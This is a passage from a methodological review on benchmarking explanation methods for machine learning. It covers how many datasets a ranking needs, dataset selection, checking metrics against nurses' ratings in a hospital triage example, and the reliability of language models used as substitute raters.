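3. Define the distance between two sets of rankings. Its square is the average similarity within the first set, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them.
4. Decide how small the distance must be for two sets to count as similar, and how often that should happen, such as 95 per cent of the time.
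5. Draw many pairs of samples from the pilot rankings and record the distances. These shrink roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ √n, so a fitted line gives the number of datasets required.
6. If that number is larger than the pilot, add datasets and repeat.

Matteucci and Neumann tried this on an existing comparison of 32 ways to encode categories. They simulated a study that began with ten datasets and added ten at a time. It stopped at 20 datasets, when the estimated number needed to reproduce the whole ranking was 13. This was close to the estimates from 30 and 40 datasets, which were both 12. For the top of the ranking, with a looser tolerance, the median estimate across 48 combinations of model, tuning and metric was about 15 datasets.

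However, two studies may find different winners even if each uses 15 datasets. With only two methods, A and B, and no ties, the distance for the top of the ranking is √2 times the difference between A's shares of wins in the two studies. The figure of 15 is based on a tolerance of √0.2, or about 0.45, so two studies count as similar if those shares differ by up to 0.32. If A won on seven of ten datasets in one study and four of ten in another, the studies would count as similar even though they favour different methods.

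External validity can also be high because the methods being compared tie. Matteucci and Neumann applied the method to tests of language models and found some tasks that most models failed. The models tied on these tasks, so the rankings were the same whichever questions were used. Rankings of explanation methods would look just as consistent if every method scored perfectly on easy datasets. The estimates also apply only to the pool that the datasets came from, and they extend to new datasets only if that pool is representative.

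### Choosing datasets that preserve a ranking

A small, well-chosen set of datasets can sometimes replace a large one. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) tests ways to choose datasets without looking at how the methods perform on them. One strategy describes each dataset with a list of numbers, starts with the most unusual dataset, and keeps adding the one furthest from those already chosen.

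For 35 methods of classifying time series, the best strategy needed only five datasets to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all 112 datasets. The next table gives the median number of datasets that different strategies needed to reach a correlation of 0.90. The last column gives the number needed when the lower end of the 95 per cent interval must also reach 0.90.

| Field | Datasets for an average of 0.90 | Datasets to reach 0.90 reliably |
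|---|---|---|
| Time series | 5 | 11 |
| Text | 5.5 | 12 |
| Recommender systems | 15 | More than 20 |

For recommender systems, no strategy for choosing datasets preserved the ranking of methods better than random choice. Gusev and Zaytsev conclude that careful selection helps only if the descriptions of the datasets capture what changes the ranking. For explanation methods, the correlation between features, the encoding and the shape of the learned function are good candidates for these descriptions, but researchers would have to test whether datasets chosen this way preserve the ranking.

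*One Table, Many Queries* (2026) selected 50 tabular datasets from 492 that earlier studies had taken from OpenML, a public repository. It removed unsuitable datasets, sorted the rest into 50 clusters and kept the dataset nearest the centre of each. The selection used no method's results, so it could not favour datasets on which a particular method did well.

Finding out which dataset properties change a ranking takes more datasets than estimating the ranking. *TabReliBench* (2026) assembled 241 datasets on the grounds that 51 were too few for a regression with many such properties.

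### How much the choice of datasets and metrics can alter a ranking

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival on 18 datasets. They ranked the methods using every combination of nine dataset selections (all 18 or one of eight subgroups), two performance metrics, four ways to fill in missing results and four ways to combine results across datasets. This gave 288 rankings, each of which a researcher could have defended.

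Twelve of the 13 methods came first or second in at least one ranking. The other method, which ignores all the patients' features, ranked third at best. Ten methods came last or nearly last in at least one ranking. The choice of metric and datasets had the largest effects, while the treatment of missing results usually mattered least.

A researcher could get a favourable result without trying all 288 combinations. When Nießl and colleagues optimised one design choice at a time for each method, eight of the 13 methods reached their highest possible rank, and eleven needed no more than two changes from the original design.

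Comparisons of explanation methods involve further choices, such as the baseline value, the number of samples and the model to explain, so their rankings may be at least as easy to change. Nobody appears to have repeated this analysis for explanation methods. Choosing the datasets and the metric before seeing any results would prevent researchers from selecting a favourable combination.

### Evidence that rankings can transfer

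In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (September 2026), Pollet and McDermott found much more consistency. They rebuilt 12 prediction algorithms and tested them on two datasets of hospital records. For each dataset, they used ten clinically important tasks and ten that involved predicting whether a randomly chosen event would occur. They then compared the algorithms' average rankings across these four settings.

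In any two settings, between 76 and 92 per cent of algorithm pairs were in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement was highest between the random tasks on the two datasets. One algorithm came first in all four settings, and the same three came last. These results are good evidence that not every new dataset will produce a new ranking.

The order of the algorithms was less consistent on individual tasks. On the clinical tasks, 15 to 17 per cent of comparisons between two algorithms reversed their average order, compared with 8 to 11 per cent on the random tasks. About 24 per cent of the variation in scores on the clinical tasks came from particular algorithms suiting particular tasks, compared with less than 10 per cent on the random tasks. Pollet and McDermott call their conclusions about transfer between datasets preliminary because they had only two datasets, both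 from hospitals.

Rankings of predictive models may transfer across datasets better than rankings of explanation methods, partly because predictions have a common standard. Researchers can check them against outcomes that the model has not seen. Explanations usually have no known correct answers to check against, and even synthetic tests may not share a metric. Lee and colleagues, for example, gave each of their synthetic datasets its own default metric.

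Explanation methods can also compute different quantities, as marginal and conditional SHAP do. The gap between those two depends on how correlated the features are, and that dependence would increase ν in the *STRABLE* formula. Prediction algorithms all predict the same outcome, although they differ in what they do well.

The third reason is that a comparison of explanations depends on the trained model as well as the dataset. Two equally accurate models can use different features, which adds variation that a comparison of predictions may not show. A direct test of all three reasons would rank predictive models and explanation methods on the same large set of datasets and compare how often each ranking changes from one dataset to another.

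Even if a ranking of explanation methods is the same on every dataset, it may only reflect how closely the metric resembles one of the methods, as with feature ablation in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark.

### The same few datasets

All these estimates assume a roughly random sample of datasets, but, as Nießl and colleagues point out, researchers often choose datasets because they are easy to obtain. In explanation research, these are often Adult Income, German Credit and COMPAS. All three describe people, and models trained on them predict income, credit risk or reoffending. Results from them may not apply to sensor readings or laboratory measurements.

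The choice of datasets can determine which explanation method comes out ahead. By Agarwal and colleagues' stability metric for logistic regression, SHAP beat LIME on four of the seven datasets listed earlier, but a study that used only the three familiar ones would have found LIME better on two of them. LIME would have come out ahead in 13 of the 35 possible sets of three.

Reuse also makes the evidence look broader than it is. If five papers report that a method won on these three datasets, there are 15 results but only three independent datasets. The later papers may show that the result holds with other models or settings, but they add no evidence about how it varies across datasets.

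Familiar datasets can also favour methods that were developed using them. Developers who test each version of a method on Adult Income may keep the settings that work well there, even if they don't intend to tailor the method to it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats a similar warning about predictive models, that papers introducing a new method often test it on a few datasets that may favour it.

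Some well-known datasets are also so easy that they don't separate good methods from bad. In Demšar's 2006 example, both versions of the algorithm he compared scored perfectly on the Mushroom dataset. Other datasets contain errors. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) reports that the 51 datasets in TabArena, a benchmark for predictive models, were manually checked for duplicate rows, mislabelled outcomes and features that give away the answer. A feature that gives away the answer could distort a comparison of explanation methods in particular, because a model may rely on it almost entirely, and any method that ranks it first would look faithful.

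## How can a metric be checked before it is relied on for a new dataset?

The most direct check is to sample explanations from the new dataset and compare the metric's scores with the quality it is meant to approximate. If that quality is how clear people find an explanation, detecting a modest correlation takes about 85 explanations and 2,000 ratings, and a modest correlation is too weak for the metric to replace the ratings. Checking a faithfulness metric requires a model whose workings are known, rather than ratings.

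### One hospital, three claims

Suppose an emergency department has a model that predicts which arriving patients will need intensive care. Its features include age, heart rate, temperature, oxygen level and whether the patient came by ambulance. Triage nurses see the model's score and a feature attribution. The hospital wants to use a feature-removal metric to choose an explanation method and later to flag poor explanations. It first has to decide what a good result on the metric would show.

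| Claim | Matching measure | Check on the metric |
|---|---|---|
| The explanations are faithful to the model | Known contributions in a simple model | Does it score the correct contributions above altered ones? |
| The explanations are clear to staff | Nurses' ratings of clarity | Do better scores go with higher ratings? |
| The explanations help with decisions | Whether triage decisions are right | Do nurses decide better with high-scoring explanations than with low-scoring ones? |

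To test the faithfulness claim, the hospital could train a points model, like the one in the loan example, on its own patients. The model's weights then give the correct contribution of each feature, measured from the average patient. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) lists comparison with a transparent model among the established tests. The hospital could then swap the contributions of two features and check whether the metric gives the original explanation a better score.

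The check should repeat the test with other settings, because Velmurugan and colleagues report that adjusting the parameters of a faithfulness test often changes its results. A baseline of zero, for instance, would give the model a patient with no heartbeat. A metric that fails on the points model is unsuitable, but passing there does not guarantee that it will pass on the more complex model.

The decision claim takes the most data to check. Detecting a rise in correct decisions from 75 to 80 per cent would take about 1,100 decisions with high-scoring explanations and 1,100 with low-scoring ones, and more if the same nurses make many of them.

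### How many explanations and ratings

To check the clarity claim, the hospital could score the explanations for 2,000 past patients, divide the range of scores into five equal bands and draw 17 explanations from each. A purely random sample might contain very few explanations with extreme scores.

The total of 85 comes from Fisher's transformation:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ atanh(0.3)]² + 3 = (2.80 ÷ 0.3095)² + 3 ≈ 85

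The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 per cent and the 0.84 to a power of 80 per cent, meaning that the study would find a significant correlation four times in five if the true correlation were 0.3. The hospital would need 85 explanations for its one dataset, as many as Liedeker and colleagues used for three datasets together.

Rating each of the 85 explanations 24 times would require 2,040 ratings. *XAI-Arena* paid online participants £6.50 to rate six explanations on eight questions each, and at that rate the ratings would cost about £2,210. Nurses are harder to recruit. The department would need 24 triage nurses to each spend about 2.8 hours rating all 85 explanations, at two minutes per explanation.

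The hospital could save time by collecting fewer ratings for each explanation and using more explanations. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ). The table uses assumed values of 0.1 for ρ and 0.35 for the correlation with perfectly reliable ratings.

| Ratings per explanation | Reliability of the average | Expected correlation | Explanations needed | Total ratings |
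|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 85 | 2,040 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 109 | 1,308 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 157 | 942 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 252 | 756 |

Six ratings per explanation would more than halve the nurses' work, but the observed correlation would understate the true correlation by more, and correcting for that would add uncertainty.

### What a correlation of 0.3 would mean

Suppose the hospital finds a correlation of 0.30 across 85 explanations. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.48, so the result is significant. But if scores and ratings follow a normal distribution, the metric picks the clearer of two random explanations with a probability of

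½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

A correlation of 0.30 corresponds to being right 60 per cent of the time, with an interval from 53 to 66 per cent. Being right 80 per cent of the time would require a correlation of 0.81.

The hospital should therefore decide before the study how strong a correlation it needs. With 85 explanations, it must observe a correlation of at least 0.65 for the whole confidence interval to lie above 0.5. The strongest correlation that Liedeker and colleagues reported for any metric had an absolute value of 0.64, and combining metrics did not reliably predict ratings either. The hospital should therefore expect most metrics to fail.

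Sampling evenly across the range also makes the correlation look stronger than it is in everyday use. If the scores in the sample have 1.5 times the standard deviation of everyday scores, a correlation of 0.30 in the sample corresponds to about 0.21 in everyday use. The hospital should report both figures, along with a plot of ratings against scores, which would show whether the relationship is curved or differs between groups of patients.

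A second hospital could not assume it would get the same result. Showing that a metric has a correlation of 0.3 at one hospital and zero at another would take about 167 explanations from each, and a claim about hospitals in general would require data from many more hospitals.

If the first hospital recorded how it tested the metric, other hospitals could more easily judge whether the result applies to them. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose a standard form for this in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*. The form covers the property the metric is meant to measure, its assumptions, the evidence for it, known failures, and ways a method could score well without being better. They fill one in for a deletion test, which removes the top features in turn. They warn that correlated features can make a good explanation score badly, and that a method could score well by choosing features whose removal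 creates unnatural inputs.

The form has a field for the type of data but none for the datasets used to validate the metric. It also has no field for whether high or low scores are better. In the completed example, a high deletion score counts as good, although a smaller area is better in the original metric.

### Should one metric be the correct one?

If two faithfulness metrics disagree about the hospital's explanations, Shanklin and colleagues argue that both can be right, because the same explanation can be read as different claims. A list of two features could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it.

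The proof uses a model that has four features and gives a case a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations on three metrics.

| Explanation | Top two features | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two are kept (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
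|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one metric, and no metric contains a calculation error. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in a common form and find that they differ in which altered cases they compare with the original, which model response they count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results.

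The purpose of an explanation can settle some of these choices. A loan denial notice explains why an applicant was refused rather than approved, which favours comparing the applicant with someone who barely qualified. United States regulators give a similar comparison as an example. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows such a comparison, but their illustration compares the applicant with a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

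Other choices remain, including how to rank features. In the earlier example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit get 2 points each from a Shapley-based method for a joint penalty of 4. If missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, a notice that lists the top two reasons leaves out both credit history and credit use, even though correcting either would help the applicant most. Ranking features by their individual effects has the opposite weakness. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so both score zero.

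So no single metric is likely to be correct for all uses, at least for feature attributions and lists of important features, the two kinds of explanation that Shanklin and colleagues analyse. The hospital can still defend a metric for a specific purpose. If nurses ask why a patient is urgent rather than routine, the replacement values should come from patients just below the threshold for urgent care. The hospital should decide this before it sees any scores.

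### Four positions on the use of metrics

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues advise practitioners to use metrics to debug an explanation's faithfulness, not as evidence of interpretability or trust. This is a sensible default for the hospital, because no metric in their study was associated with higher clarity. They make an exception for metrics proved to match human outcomes, and the hospital's rating study would test for such a match. Using a metric for debugging is not automatically safe either, because a metric that fails on the points model would lead the hospital to look for faults in the wrong place.

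Their advice on methods shows why the claim has to be stated first. They recommend the conditional version of SHAP for clarity but warn that it raises confidence without improving accuracy.

Velmurugan and colleagues favour standardised criteria. They reviewed 65 papers on tabular data and derived 20 criteria in six groups, with guidance on when and how to test each. Shared definitions would make studies easier to compare, but the hospital would still have to decide which criterion to use. In one of their scenarios, a company wants to know whether the features in an explanation are enough to produce a prediction, and whether a particular feature is necessary for it. Those questions correspond to the last two metrics in the four-feature example, which gave different winners. The review also left out papers that evaluate only counterfactual methods, so it offers little help with metrics like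 those in Liedeker and colleagues' study.

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, would start by defining the specific decision that the explanations are meant to support. They then choose methods to compare, including alternatives that involve no explanation, and move from tests that need few resources to studies with real users. Besides the fraud experiments, they describe a simplified version of matching papers to peer reviewers. Participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods mostly found them helpful but made worse decisions than those who saw only the model's score. Highlighting the passages that a paper and a reviewer's profile had in common worked better, although it did not explain the model. A hospital that compared only explanation methods would miss this kind of alternative.

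One inexpensive test replaces people with a simulated user, a second model that receives what a participant would see and learns to predict the right answer. At Feedzai, tests with simulated users led to the same negative conclusion as tests with fraud analysts. However, the hospital's explanations are calculated from the patient's data, so a simulated user with that data and enough training examples could learn nothing new from them. An explanation could therefore fail this test even if it saved a nurse time.

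Sokol and Vogt suggest testing each part of the system separately and then the whole, as software engineers do. The hospital would check the attribution by computer and the chart with nurses. If nurses rejected an explanation, the separate checks would help the hospital tell whether the attribution was wrong, the chart was confusing, or the model relied on something odd. Sokol and Vogt warn that an effective but incorrect explanation can be dangerous, and clarity ratings alone would not detect the error.

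They go too far in arguing that a new method for generating counterfactuals needs only technical tests because people have already tested that type of explanation thoroughly. They also say that results from user studies may not transfer to other uses, and the differences between the mushroom and obesity explanations support this. A new method can change how many features people see, and the hospital would need to know how nurses respond to that.

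### Language models as substitute judges

A language model could supply thousands of ratings for less than the cost of the nurses' time. *XAI-Arena*, published in September 2026, tests this idea with GPT-5.4. The model receives a description of the task and an explanation, takes the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user, and gives scores from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions. The study covers five explanation methods and uses both synthetic data and three real datasets. It produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

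The researchers recruited 48 people to compare these with human ratings. The main comparison used four text explanations of one customer's case from a telephone company's dataset. Across the 32 combinations of explanation and dimension, human and model ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693.

That figure is weak evidence that the model can pick the better explanation. GPT-5.4's average rating across the main study was 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability, meaning how much an explanation helps somebody take the right next step. If people also rate most explanations as clearer than they are actionable, the combined correlation will be high even when people and the model disagree about every pair of explanations.

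The correlations within each dimension are more relevant. They are 1.0 for simplicity, 0.39 for clarity and −0.89 for actionability. Each is based on four explanations, too few for even a perfect correlation to be significant. Still, the negative correlation is a reason for caution about one of the study's main findings, that GPT-5.4 considered counterfactuals the most actionable type of explanation.

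Nobody tested whether the agreement between GPT-5.4 and human raters changes with the dataset, since all the human ratings concern one case. GPT-5.4's ratings were similar on synthetic and real data, but this is no evidence that people's ratings would be. If people's preferences differ between datasets, a judge that rates the same way on every dataset will match them on some and not on others.

GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings may partly reflect the reputations of the explanation methods. GPT-5.4 saw each method's name but could not run the model being explained, so it could not check faithfulness directly. The method accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the ratings, with SHAP rated highest and LIME lowest. The ratings correlated with stability but had almost no correlation with a feature-removal test (−0.13). Researchers could test whether reputation affected the ratings by swapping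 the names and leaving the explanations unchanged.

The ratings also depend on which model is the judge. On overall interpretability, GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with those of Claude Opus 4.7 but only 0.18 with those of Mistral Small 4. The correlation between Claude's and Mistral's ratings was close to zero (−0.015).

Sokol and Vogt doubt that language models can replace people in these studies, because each use has its own context. *XAI-Arena* recommends its method for screening, alongside human studies. The hospital can treat a language model as one more automated metric. Once nurses have rated the 85 explanations, comparing a model's ratings with theirs takes very little extra work.

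### What practitioners do now

For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine researchers and practitioners about evaluating AI-generated text, including explanations. The five who worked in industry said they almost always defaulted to automated judges because human ratings took too long. One academic described collecting human ratings for a small subset and comparing them with the automated scores. Another participant said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it."

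The interviews led to a tool for evaluating answers to questions about images, so they are only indirect evidence about tabular data. Still, checking a few scores by eye works well for finding faults. If 10 per cent of explanations have a particular fault, a random sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspection can also expose a fault in the metric. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, a metric hid the possible answers before scoring an explanation. The question was about the colour of a shirt, so hiding the colours removed most of the evidence the metric needed.

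Inspection is much worse at showing that a metric agrees with people in general. With ten explanations, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.86, and one person's judgment may differ from that of the staff who will use the explanations. Agreement with personal judgment is also the wrong test of faithfulness. A nurse might reject an explanation that correctly shows the model lowering a patient's urgency because of a quirk in the data, even though the hospital especially needs to see such explanations.
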